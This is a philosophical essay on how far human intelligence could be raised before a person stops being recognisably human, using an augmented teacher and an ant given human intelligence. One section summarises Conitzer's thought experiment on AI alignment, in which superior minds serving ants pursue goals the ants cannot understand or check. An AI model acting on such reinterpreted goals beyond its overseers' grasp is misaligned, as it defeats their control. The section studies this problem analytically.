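# How far human intelligence can be increased before a person stops being recognisably human

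## What "recognisably human" can mean

Cognitive augmentation is any biological or technological intervention that improves what a person can remember, understand or work out. Coffee is a weak form of it, and a drug that sharpened memory for life, an edited gene or a brain implant would also count. Since the 1990s philosophers have argued about how far such changes should go, and this repeatedly leads them to argue about what would remain of a person whose intelligence far exceeded any human's today. People tend to express the worry as "she wouldn't be human any more" or "she wouldn't be herself". These are different worries, and either could be right without the other.

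One case will help to keep them apart. Take a teacher in her forties. She teaches chemistry at a secondary school, has a husband and a sister, and plays cards on Thursdays with friends she has known since university. Imagine her at three levels of augmentation:

- **The mnemonist's level.** She has the memory of an excellent mnemonist, someone who can look through a shuffled pack of cards once and recite it. The rest of her mind stays as it was.
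- **The polymath's level.** She matches the best human performance in every field. She proves theorems alongside the best mathematicians, picks up languages as fast as the fastest learners, and writes as well as the best novelists.
- **The far level.** Her lead over the rest of us is as large as our lead over other animals.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who welcomes small enhancements and opposes large ones, distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement keeps a person's important abilities inside the range that is "currently possible" for people, or not far beyond it, while radical enhancement takes them to levels that "greatly exceed" that range (quoted in Blackford, 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). Agar's examples of the present limits are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the long life of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Blackford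 uses "enhancement" to mean a technological intervention that increases a capacity which no disease, injury or other impairment has reduced. Restoring a stroke patient's memory is therefore therapy, though he grants that the line between therapy and enhancement is notoriously hard to draw.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. A woman who stayed vigorous to the age of 300, with an ordinary mind, would therefore be posthuman. Although "posthuman" sounds like a synonym for "no longer human", the definition doesn't rule out her also being human. Bostrom remarks at the end of his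 paper that this depends on what we mean by "human".

The far level is plainly both radical and posthuman, and the mnemonist's level is neither. The polymath's level is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether intelligence is one thing or several. Taken one at a time, the teacher's abilities never exceed what some human being can already do, so each change is moderate. But nobody has ever had all of those abilities at once, and if general intellect is a single quantity, hers greatly exceeds the human maximum.

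### More of what?

For most purposes, intelligence is several capacities. Bostrom's account of cognition includes memory, deductive and analogical reasoning, and attention, along with special faculties for appreciating music, humour, narration, mathematics and more. One of these can easily improve without the others. A teacher with a mnemonist's memory could repeat a lecture on quantum chemistry word for word and understand it no better than she did before.

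"More intelligence" can mean more speed, more memory, more breadth, or new kinds of concept. Agar discusses Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. It had speed and memory without breadth: according to the review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it held 700,000 games in memory and evaluated 200 million positions a second. A person with that capacity on a chip in her brain would be a superhuman chess player but otherwise as clever as before. The polymath's level is mostly a gain in breadth.

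New kinds of concept are the hardest gain to picture, but the far level could hardly be reached without them. Humans have concepts that dogs lack, and a dog whose brain ran a thousand times faster would still not know what a mortgage is. Bostrom tries to convey a similar gap between humans and posthumans by imagining a person who has just turned 170 and talks with her contemporaries in a language that grew out of English, sharing thoughts that unaugmented people could not think. He also compares us to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love. He concedes that our ability to imagine posthuman life concretely soon trails off. We should expect this, because if the new concepts are really new, any description of them in ordinary English describes something else.

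More of an ability is not always better for the person who has it. Bostrom notes that it is far from obvious how readily a person should forget certain kinds of facts and experiences. A teacher with a perfect memory would remember all her students' names, but she might also remember every quarrel with her husband word for word. Bostrom also notes that adults, though vastly more capable than infants, have lost the ability to learn a language without an accent.

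### Four questions under one phrase

The question of whether the augmented teacher would still be "the same" can be about numerical identity or qualitative similarity. Numerical identity is being the same individual at two times, and qualitative similarity is being alike in properties. The teacher is the same individual as the baby in her mother's photographs, though she barely resembles that baby now. Two new copies of her textbook are alike in every respect but are still two books. In ordinary speech, "the same person" can have either meaning. A husband who says that his wife "hasn't been the same person since her father died" means that the woman he married has changed.

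With that distinction in hand, the worry about the teacher divides into four questions:

- Is the augmented woman the same individual as the teacher?
- Is she the same kind of being, that is, still human?
- Does she have the same character, meaning her lasting values, attachments, emotional dispositions and manner, as distinct from her abilities?
- Can other people still recognise her, in the full sense of knowing her and loving her, and not merely of picking out her face?

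It would be convenient if the answers always travelled together. They don't.

A woman in the late stages of severe dementia may have lost her convictions, her humour and most of her attachments, and with them her character. Nobody doubts that she is human, and her family take her to be the same individual who brought them up, though some theories of personal identity would make that doubtful.

A perfect replica is the reverse case, because it preserves character and recognisability but not numerical identity. Suppose a machine records the state of every cell in the teacher's body and builds an exact copy beside her. The copy has her values and her jokes, and seems to remember her time at university. Her husband could not tell the two apart, but they are two separate women, and the copy is not the one he married.

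Recognition can also fail on its own. A stroke might paralyse the teacher completely, including her eyes, and leave her mind intact. She would still be human and the same individual, with the same character, but no one could communicate with her until someone found a way to read her thoughts.

Bostrom's example of an overnight treatment for ageing isolates the question of kind well. A scientist alters the patient's cells so that they stop ageing. Bostrom says the patient might reasonably fear that a failed procedure would stop her from waking up, but would have no reason to fear that a successful one would. She wakes as the same individual with the same character, and her husband recognises her at once. If she then stays healthy for several centuries, she has a posthuman capacity, and almost the only question left is whether she is still human.

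Agar takes an example from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it, aliens take over the minds and bodies of sleeping people. The victims keep all their personal memories, but they now hold the aliens' values and cannot examine those values critically. They have lost love, ambition, desire and faith, and they think life is enormously better this way. Agar concludes that they have lost their humanity. A victim asked about her wedding day would still get every detail right, so memory alone is a poor guide to whether character has survived.

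The reviewer is uneasy about this example, with some reason. Anti-Communists in the 1950s thought an alien ideology had taken over the minds of American converts to Communism, and he imagines that Romans thought much the same of early Christians, and southern segregationists of civil rights advocates. "She is no longer human" can be a way of objecting to somebody's new opinions. The snatched ought to differ from converts in being unable to assess the values they now hold. But hostile observers have always alleged the same of converts, and it is hard to check from outside.

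The four questions also do not become pressing in any fixed order as intelligence rises. In Bostrom's story of gradual enhancement, the person at an early stage gives up weekends in the pub talking football with old friends and finds new friends who care about the things that now seem important to her. She has already left her old social life, though all her capacities are still within the natural human range and neither her individuality nor her humanity is in danger.

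### Three accounts of being human

Of the four questions, the one about kind depends most directly on the meaning of "human", which is disputed. Philosophers have used the word in at least three senses, and the answer for the teacher is different under each.

The plainest meaning of "recognisably human" is membership of the species *Homo sapiens*. An organism belongs to the species because members of the species produced it and because it has a place in their network of mating and reproduction. A creature exactly like us that evolved separately on another planet would not be *Homo sapiens*. Most philosophers of biology have given up the idea that members share some defining inner feature, in the way that all gold atoms have 79 protons, for reasons laid out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*. Evolution needs variation, so even if every human being alive today shared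 some trait, their descendants might not. Some people lack legs, an inner organ, or the capacity for language, and are still biologically human. The entry also rejects the common assumption that the whole species must share at least some genetic property.

The teacher has human parents, so on this account she is human at the mnemonist's level, the polymath's level and the far level. That answer is definite, but nothing anyone does to her mind could change it, so it can't explain why anyone would be worried. Oddly, the account also makes it doubtful that her replica is human, because the replica came out of a machine and has no parents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of biology David Hull suggested that a synthetic being might count as human if it had children with ordinary humans, but it would be strange for the husband to wait for that before deciding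 whether he was living with a human.

A lineage might leave the human species even if one woman can't. Blackford recounts that in 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted a "splitting of the human" into one branch that perfected ordinary humanity and another that went beyond it. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, thinks a clean split unlikely and expects a continuum of differently modified people overlapping with the unmodified. Either change would take a population and many generations, and the teacher's friends would have formed their view of her long before it was complete.

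A looser account defines human beings by a cluster of typical traits. They have two legs and one heart, feel pain and a range of emotions, perceive, reason and talk. No single trait is necessary, and having enough of them is sufficient. The survey *Recent work on human nature* (2014) calls one version "property cluster essentialism" and classes it as an attempt to preserve two traditional roles of essences, defining a kind and explaining how its members behave. The account is attractive because an amputee and a man who has never learned to speak count as human without special exceptions. The difficulty is deciding which traits to list. Evolutionary biology does not single out any condition of an organism as the normal one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have often used talk of the normal to exclude and oppress others, so anyone who privileges certain traits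 needs good reasons.

On the trait-cluster account, the teacher is easily recognisable as human at the mnemonist's level, where one trait has moved to the edge of its usual range. She is still recognisable at the polymath's level, since she has lost none of the traits on the list. At the far level, the result depends on whether the traits have upper limits, which the list usually leaves out. If the trait is "can reason", she has it in abundance. If it is "reasons roughly as people do, with their typical blind spots and at their typical pace", she lacks it, and probably lacks several others for the same reason. Disability has forced us to think about lower limits, but we have had no occasion to think about upper ones because nobody has ever come near them. We would have to decide on those limits before we could use the account to classify her.

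The third use of "human" is evaluative and refers to an ideal. Aristotle thought that a living thing's nature includes the mature form it ought to reach, and modern writers who call some technology "dehumanising" have a similar standard in mind. Bostrom quotes the bioethicist Leon Kass, who holds that we owe a particular respect to our own given nature. Kass says that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so as well.

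The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the essential human quality "Factor X". A reviewer for The Christian Century summarises it as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions, and finds the list thin because it leaves out faith, hope and love. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a talk on his book of the same name, Fukuyama argued that equal political rights rest on the observation that people everywhere share a common human essence. He said women and black Americans won rights as others came to see that no group is born fit to rule another. He warned that genetic enhancement could make it false that all people share this essence.

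By this standard, the far-level teacher does better than any of us on reason and language. If the human ideal is the development of reason, as one old tradition has it, then Bostrom is right that becoming posthuman would fulfil it. Fukuyama himself comes close to accepting that ideal. In Christianity Today's interview *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he names reason, learning and the ability to change our opinions among the capabilities that nature gives us, and concludes that a way of life which permits such growth is better. But pure reason can't be the standard for being human, because a non-human could meet it more fully than a person does. For Aquinas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, rational beings also include angels and God.

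That leaves the emotions and moral choice, and a rise in intelligence does not by itself determine whether a person keeps them. Kass thinks that technical mastery of our own nature will inevitably produce "souls without loves and longings", and he cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that most of Huxley's citizens have stunted minds and feelings, so they are a warning about taking capacities away. His reply seems to me decisive about the novel, but it does not show that adding capacities is safe. A teacher at the mnemonist's level who stopped caring about her sister would fall short of the ideal, while one at the far level who cared as much as ever might not.

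A deeper objection to the ideal is that it may have no basis in nature at all. Fukuyama himself states a version of it in the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, where he imagines someone asking why we should keep a set of emotional responses that evolution happened to leave us with. Hull made the same point from biology in *On Human Nature*. He argued that if all humans now share some set of traits, that is largely an evolutionary accident, and that anyone who bases ethics on human nature bases it on historical happenstance. A defender can answer that love is worth keeping whatever its origins. I think that is correct, but the case for keeping love then rests on its value, and calling it "human" adds emphasis but no support.

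### Why vague edges do no harm

So "human" is ambiguous, and we can resolve that by saying which sense we mean. But whichever sense we choose will still be vague. Suppose an implant improves the teacher's memory by one per cent a month. No single month will turn moderate enhancement into radical enhancement, or make a cluster of typical traits no longer typical enough. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the distinction is unreal, or that anyone who worries about crossing the line is worrying about a fiction.

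A difference can be real without a sharp boundary, as the origin of our own species shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the separation of *Homo sapiens* from its relatives to an estimated 150,000 years ago, while Blackford gives the species an age of 200,000 to 300,000 years. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about evidence, but even perfect evidence would not reveal a first human being, a baby who was *Homo sapiens* and whose mother was not. Humans are still different from the ape-like ancestor they share with chimpanzees.

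The same holds for enhancement. Blackford allows that we could argue about whether a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be a moderate or a radical enhancement, but a runner with internal machinery who keeps up with a cheetah is clearly a radical case. Agar also concedes the grey area, but it doesn't undermine his objections because he aims them only at clear cases. Vagueness would damage an argument that depended on an exact threshold, such as a case for a law permitting augmentation up to a certain score and forbidding it one point higher. Even then, legislators set exact ages for voting and driving, though they know that people change little on the birthday they qualify.

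A better complaint concerns the phrase "currently possible". The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that computers have already raised our intellectual powers far beyond anything possible at the end of the eighteenth century, so a critic of that period could have condemned today's mathematicians as radically enhanced. Agar's terms therefore need a date, and someone has to decide whether a person's computer counts towards their abilities. Once both are settled, the terms work well enough. The teacher is clearly a case of moderate enhancement at the mnemonist's level and of radical enhancement at the far level. At the polymath's level, two well-informed people could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether to call her enhancement moderate or radical.

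## The ant given human-level intelligence

At the far level of augmentation, the teacher's lead over us is as large as our lead over other animals, which makes the teacher's mind hard for us to picture. A jump that ends at our own level is easier to examine, so we can imagine a worker ant given the intelligence of an ordinary human adult. Because we know what such an adult can do, we can ask in some detail how much of the ant would be left. If the answer is almost nothing, that suggests little of the teacher would be left at the far level either.

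This thought experiment seems to have no particular inventor, but there are similar ones in earlier work. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin asked what would become of a bee with the intellect of a human. In *Comparative Social Theory*, the entomologist Edward O. Wilson (1979) imagined a civilisation of scholarly termites. Both wanted to know where morality comes from and considered whole species, whereas the question here is about a single ant.

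### What there is to lose

An ant is commonly estimated to have about 250,000 neurons, though the number varies between species. A human brain has some 86 billion, roughly 340,000 times as many. An ant relies mostly on smell, which she uses to find food and recognise nestmates. In some species, workers carry a corpse to the refuse heap once it smells of oleic acid, and they will do the same to a live nestmate if an experimenter dabs a little of the acid on her. In many species, workers change jobs as they age, nursing the brood when young and foraging when older.

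People disagree about how much mind is behind all this. The Conversation's *We've been looking at ant intelligence the wrong way* cites Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), in which he imagined an ant taking an irregular, hard-to-describe path across a beach. Simon attributed the path's complexity to the surface of the beach. He seems to have gone too far. According to Scientific American, decades of later research have shown insects to be complex and intelligent enough that Simon would be surprised.

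Some of what we admire in ants also belongs to the colony, not to any single ant. According to an article in Prospect, a colony has no central seat of experience, and its queen has no great powers of perception or decision. Yet the whole colony can share a misperception, as if it had a single view of the world.

An individual ant therefore has a "character" only in a loose sense. She has strong drives to feed larvae, follow trails and attack intruders, but we don't know whether she feels anything when she acts on them. We should still count these drives as her character, because otherwise she would have nothing to lose and we couldn't learn anything about the teacher from her case.

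### Three ways of making her clever

The smallest change gives the ant human-level reasoning and leaves her senses and drives alone, assuming that the extra machinery could fit in her head, which it couldn't. She still finds her way by smell and feels the urge to tend a hungry larva. But she can now remember yesterday, plan for next week, and wonder why she spends her life feeding her mother's children. When a nestmate smells of oleic acid but is plainly walking about, she still feels the urge to drag the nestmate to the refuse heap, but knows that it would be a mistake.

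Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows and feel some sympathy for them. An animal with a good enough memory keeps recalling its past actions, including the times when a brief, strong urge such as hunger overcame the social instinct. The hunger is soon over and hard to recall vividly, while the social instinct remains unsatisfied, so the animal feels something like remorse. Language lets the community say what it expects of its members, and habit strengthens the tendency to comply. On this account, a reasoning ant that ate while the larvae went hungry would regret it.

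Darwin expected a social animal with human-level intelligence to develop a morality unlike ours. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Wilson imagined ten-kilogram termites with universities, whose moral philosophers find it self-evident that termites should love the dark, revere the caste system, reject personal rights and, when ill, let their nestmates eat them.

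If Darwin and Wilson are right, much of the ant remains, because her drives have become her values. But they were describing populations whose members talk to one another, and this ant has no one to talk to. Darwin expected the community's opinion to become the main guide to conduct, and her nestmates can't form opinions. They would still recognise her, because she smells the same as before, but only in the thin sense of identifying her.

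A more drastic surgeon rebuilds the ant's whole brain on the human plan, with human emotions, curiosity and humour. She keeps her body and her ancestry, so anyone who defines species by descent will still call her an ant. She may remember where the food was, if the surgeon can translate a map made of smells into something a human mind can use. But he has destroyed her character by replacing her motives, which he could have done without making her any cleverer. The speed of the change may matter too. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre argues that nearly instant enhancement is closer to death than gradual, effortful self-improvement is, because a sudden change loses more of what matters.

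One could also leave the ant as she is and connect her to a reasoner outside her body. The reasoner receives whatever her antennae pick up, works out what to do, and steers her with puffs of artificial scent. This preserves everything about the ant, but it is doubtful that *she* has become intelligent. The Daily Ant's *Philosophy Phriday Antarean Antheads* (2017) describes huge creatures whose minds run on colonies of insects living inside them. The creatures love Shakespeare, but no single insect has any idea of him. The assisted ant is in much the same position as one of those insects, since the understanding belongs to a larger system of which she is a small part. It also matters whether the reasoner serves her aims or uses her to pursue its own. Some real devices raise a similar question about the people who use them.

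### The argument

The case against radical enhancement that people draw from the ant has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an ant acquired human-level intelligence, almost nothing of her character would survive.
2. Radical enhancement would be a comparable jump for a human being.
3. So almost nothing of a radically enhanced human being's character would survive.

Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* reaches a similar conclusion from theories of personal identity, warning that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you. It is about whether the same individual survives, whereas the ant argument is about character.

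The claim about the ant is clearly true only of the rebuilt ant. The reasoning ant keeps all her drives, at least at first, and the assisted ant loses nothing. A defender of the argument therefore needs a reason to think that a large enough rise in intelligence always amounts to rebuilding the ant. One possible reason is that an ant's own reasoning would gradually weaken her drives. The drive to serve the colony is the best one to test this on, because it is an ant's closest equivalent to love.

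### Would she still be loyal?

If a gardener puts down poisoned bait that smells like food, an ordinary ant will carry it home. A reasoning ant who works out what the bait is will feel the same pull, but if she cares about the colony she will leave the bait and try to block the trail. To do so, she must resist loyalty as a drive and act on loyalty as a value. If she blocks the trail, her loyalty has survived the change, and it now does the colony more good than it did as a drive.

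The ant might also reason her way out of her loyalty. She could discover that she is loyal because ancestors who served their relatives left more copies of their genes, and decide that this is no reason to spend her life carrying other ants' food. But at least in humans, knowing where an attachment came from does not usually end it. Few people who accept a similar explanation of parental love stop loving their children.

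In 1872 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised a different doubt. According to Darwin, Sidgwick felt sure that a superior bee would find a milder way of controlling the population than killing its relatives. Darwin doubted that a cleverer bee would be gentler, because human societies had themselves turned to female infanticide. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe thought the bee example reversed social duty, and feared that general acceptance of Darwin's theory would end human virtue. Darwin replied that the bees' instincts had arisen for the good of the community.

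Sidgwick thought that intelligence would bring better values, whatever the animal started with, while Darwin thought that it would work on the instincts already there. Neither had a way to test his view. If Sidgwick was right, the ant's old character would fade as she grew wiser, and we might not be sorry to lose some of it. On Darwin's view, we should expect her loyalty to last.

Wilson considers the possibility that there is only one evolutionary route to civilisation, which would help the argument from the ant. That route may require communication mainly by sight and sound, a brain of at least ten billion neurons, and a mammalian kind of social life. Every civilised species would then be at least roughly like us, and a species of ants could not become civilised and stay ant-like. Wilson says he very much doubts that there is only one route. Even if there is, it limits what evolution can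 produce over millions of years, and a surgeon working on one ant need not follow it.

So the claim that almost nothing of the ant would survive is much weaker than it first appears. It probably appeals partly because people confuse the share of the ant that survives with the share of the new mind that came from the ant. Even if all the ant's drives survived, they would make up only a tiny part of a mind that also contained arithmetic, jokes, regrets and a theory of the weather. The same could happen to the teacher at the far level. She might love her husband as much as ever while that love took up a thousandth of her attention. He might well mind, but he would be objecting to how much else was now in her mind, since nothing he had loved would be missing.

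An ant's drives work without reasoning, so we can imagine adding reasoning and leaving them unchanged. The teacher's character is more closely tied to her abilities. She is patient with slow pupils partly because she remembers finding chemistry hard, and her jokes depend on her noticing the same things her friends notice, at about the same speed. An increase in intelligence that left all of an ant's drives unchanged could therefore still change a person a good deal.

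### Is the human jump comparable?

We can't use neuron counts to determine whether a human being could make a jump as large as the ant's. If the teacher had 340,000 times as many neurons, each weighing the same as now, her brain would weigh about 450 tonnes. More neurons also don't reliably mean more intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many as we do. We could stipulate that the far level is as far above us as we are above ants, which would make the premise true by definition, but there may be no such level.

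The best reason for thinking there is no comparable gap above human intelligence is that human minds may already be universal. Given enough time, and enough paper to make up for a limited memory, a person can follow any procedure that anyone can write down. An ant couldn't do long division with any amount of time or paper. On this view, a mind crosses a threshold somewhere between ants and people, when it acquires language, abstraction and the ability to reason about any subject, and beyond it minds differ only in degree. The far-level teacher would be much faster and would hold far more in her head, but the present teacher could in principle reach all the same thoughts, given a good library and a few thousand years.

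The case for universality is weaker than it looks. A clerk could correctly check a million-line proof one line at a time and have no idea why the theorem is true. Mathematicians have proved that certain simple machines, given unlimited memory, can carry out any computation, but nobody has proved anything similar about learning or understanding. Many adults also never master algebra, and a believer in universality has to say either that they are below the threshold or that they would master it eventually. If the ability to understand increases gradually instead of at a threshold, it is less obvious that it can't increase beyond the human level.

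In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2025) doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing of significance lies beyond what humans can learn to understand. He adds that humans appeared so recently that it would be surprising if we had already got about as far as minds like ours can go. He also points to quantum physics, where a century of work has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding. The example is suggestive, though a believer in universality could answer that physicists use the theory with great success and don't need an intuitive understanding of it.

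Believers in the comparison reply that an ant couldn't see what she lacked either. If there were concepts as far beyond us as mortgages are beyond ants, we should expect to feel just as we do now, with nothing obviously missing. That is correct, so our sense of completeness is poor evidence for universality. But it is no evidence for a higher threshold either, since we should expect to have it whether or not such concepts exist.

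The comparison fails more clearly because a human being can try to influence how the change affects her. The ant has no conception of herself, so before the operation she can't hope that her loyalty will survive it. The teacher can hope to keep her attachments, and if the process allows, keeping them can be one of its aims. She can also write down what she cares about, ask her sister to tell her when she is becoming unbearable, and stop halfway. This might not work, since at some stage she may stop wanting to keep her attachments, but a prediction based on the ant leaves out her ability to try.

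Universality, even if true, would not guarantee that her character stayed the same. A woman who thought a thousand times faster than her husband would experience his ten-second pause as nearly three hours of waiting, and this could change her feelings for him even if she gained no new concepts.

### Other animals with human minds

Several philosophers and novelists have also imagined animals with human minds, usually to settle some other question, so we have to be careful about what we borrow from them.

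In the debate over abortion, Michael Tooley imagined a chemical that, when injected into a kitten's brain, would make it grow into a cat with a humanlike brain and all the psychological capabilities of an adult human. He argued that the grown cat would have as serious a right to life as we have, but that it would not be seriously wrong to kill a newborn kitten instead of injecting it. He also held that stopping a process is morally no different from declining to start it, when the motives are the same and the effort is small. It follows that if someone injects a kitten by accident, killing it before it develops these capabilities is not seriously wrong either. Tooley concluded that the mere potential to become a thinking being doesn't confer a right to life, and that a human fetus therefore doesn't have one on that ground.

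The kitten is more like the rebuilt ant than the reasoning ant, except that it changes gradually and while very young. It has hardly any character to lose, so Tooley had no need to ask whether its likings would survive. But he also thought that a being has a serious right to life only if it conceives of itself as a continuing subject of experiences. By that standard, the ant has no such right until she acquires human-level intelligence and, with it, a conception of herself as someone who could survive or fail to survive.

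Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* uses the example of a Superchimp, a chimpanzee with mental powers far above the norm for its species, in an argument about misfortune. McMahan, a philosopher, distinguishes an individual's level of well-being from what he calls its fortune, meaning how well its life is going relative to some standard. A dog has a lower level of well-being than we do but may still be flourishing as a dog. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, by contrast, reportedly let his cat stay asleep in his favourite armchair because he pitied its misfortune in being a cat.

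Most of us would say that McTaggart was using the wrong standard. The usual alternative, which McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, compares an individual's well-being with the levels open to a creature that has the mental capacities typical of its species. The Superchimp is a problem for this account. If an injury reduced it to the powers of an ordinary chimpanzee, it would be doing perfectly well by the norm for chimpanzees, yet it would plainly have suffered a terrible loss. In a doctoral thesis, Ross (2020) tests the account against two Superchimp cases. Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, partly defends species norms and argues that McMahan's own theory ought to give them some role.

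For the teacher, this means that once she has gained new powers, the norms of her species are a poor guide to whether her life is going well. A far-level woman could be happier than any human in history and still be badly off if loneliness or injury kept her far below what she was capable of. Species may also be a poor guide to moral status. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends the view that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on its group. He thinks most people would give a genetically anomalous animal a higher status than other animals if it turned out to be self-conscious and autonomous. The reasoning ant would qualify for this higher status.

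Unlike the ant argument, *If You Were a Cat, You Would Want More*, by the writer Daniel Faggella (2013), uses an animal to recommend enhancement. Faggella starts from John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and that a pig who disagrees knows only its own side of the question. A cat that lived as a human long enough to learn language, form relationships and paint might well refuse to go back. Faggella argues that human life is unlikely to be the top of the scale, so we should expect to feel the same after our own enhancement. He suspects that much of the resistance to enhancement comes from fear of uncertainty.

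Faggella may be right about what the cat would say, but the creature making the choice already has a human mind, which naturally prefers a human life. The victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* also think that life has improved enormously, and nobody trusts their judgment. Mill's test needs a judge who knows both lives, so the former cat would have to remember what being a cat was like, and remember it fairly. Even then, the new life could be much better than the old one and still contain very little of the cat, so Faggella's conclusion and that of the ant argument could both be true.

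The best-known animals of this kind are in David Brin's science fiction novels. Humans have given dolphins and chimpanzees speech and human-like intelligence, a process Brin calls uplift. His dolphins fly starships but still feel drawn to an older, dreamlike way of thinking, which can take over under stress. They are much closer to the reasoning ant than to the rebuilt one. This is weak evidence that character would survive, however, because a novelist writing about dolphins needs readers to recognise them as dolphins.

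Some people seriously propose uplift. First Things' *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution* (2012) reports, with exasperation, on interviews by the futurist George Dvorsky. According to this account, some interviewees think we ought to raise animals to personhood to make up for the injustice of evolution. The blogger suspects that they mainly want to end the idea that humans are exceptional.

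Another sceptical piece, *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* (2011), discusses a real animal, Nim, a chimpanzee at the centre of an experiment meant to disprove the claim that language is unique to humans. James Marsh, who directed a documentary about him, said that Nim had a chimpanzee's nature and that it remained "an incredibly forceful part of his life". Nim's case is good evidence that a change of surroundings doesn't erase an animal's nature. But nobody had altered his brain, so the case doesn't show whether his nature would have survived a large rise in intelligence.

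### Judging from below

In all these cases we look down at the smaller mind, but Conitzer's paper puts the smaller mind in charge. The paper is about the hope of "aligning" a superintelligent AI system, which means getting it to do what we want. Since we can't describe options that humans could never dream of, Conitzer asks what it would look like if ants had somehow aligned *us*. His humans have to do what the ants want, as understood through the ants' own concepts, and he describes the results in seven short imaginary memoirs.

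In one of them, the humans build bridges for their colonies and throw spears at anteaters. When a disease begins killing the ants, the humans carry on with their tasks because they have never developed a theory of infection. In another, the humans have learned to enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the nests to spear them. Some of the anteaters reach the ants before the humans can kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and they couldn't grasp the idea of an anteater farm even if somebody explained it.

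Conitzer then tries various safeguards. One group of humans studies the world in its spare time and identifies the deadly fungus, but still does little for the ants beyond building bridges and killing predators. Another may only give the ants information. It can tell them where food and predators are but can't explain disease. A third may act only in ways that ants would recognise. It leads infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

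The last two memoirs give the humans much more freedom. In one, they treat the ant hill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting it, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would probably want some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the options would be a different sort of creature.

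Conitzer sets aside people merging with machines or altering their own brains. In his analogy, humans serve the ants, and no ant becomes human. But the difficulty he describes also arises when a more intelligent mind develops from a less intelligent one. Suppose the reasoning ant learns about the fungus, stops foraging and spends her days working on a cure. By any test an ordinary ant could apply, she has deserted, because she brings home no food and ignores the trails. Yet she is doing more for the colony than any ant before her. A reasoning ant who farmed anteaters for the pleasure of killing them would pass the same test, because ordinary ants want anteaters dead.

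The teacher's husband would have a similar problem at the far level. He now sees her love in their Thursday card games, her impatience with his driving, and her hand on his shoulder when he is worried. If all of that stopped, her love might be ending, or it might be taking a form he could not recognise. He could ask her, but he would have to take her explanation largely on trust. He could ask her before the enhancement what she would want her later self to do, but Conitzer's doubt about the Council applies to her too, because by the time she could understand the choices she would no longer be quite the same woman.

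## Whether the augmented being is the same individual

Enhancement to the far level might end the teacher's existence and replace her with a cleverer woman, without her husband knowing. If so, the teacher gained nothing from it. Whether she survives is a question of numerical identity, and philosophers disagree about the answer because they disagree about what a person is.

For several of them the answer also depends on the method. Suppose the teacher could reach the far level in three ways. Gene therapy could make her own brain slowly grow better tissue. Surgeons could replace her neurons with faster artificial ones, a few at a time, over several years. Or technicians could scan her brain, destroying it in the process, and run an improved version of her mind on a computer, which enthusiasts call uploading. The three resulting women might be equally brilliant and would all answer to the teacher's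 name.

### Memory, and chains of memory

John Locke began the modern debate in 1694, when he added a chapter on identity to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He thought that a person goes wherever her consciousness goes. If a prince's consciousness, with its memories of his life, entered a cobbler's body, the person in the cobbler's body would be the prince. On this view the far-level woman is the teacher as long as she is conscious of the teacher's past as her own, whether or not she has the teacher's neurons.

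Locke's readers usually take him to mean that memory makes someone the same person over time. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid published an objection. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes a young officer, who remembers the flogging and captures an enemy flag. The officer becomes an old general, who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory is the test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. This is a contradiction, because if the first two claims are true, the general must be the same person as the boy.

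Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the most influential modern book on the subject, avoids the problem by distinguishing two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or trait. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next in a person's life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The general has few direct links with the boy but is continuous with him through the officer. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, describes Parfit's favoured account of identity as psychological continuity that has not branched into two people.

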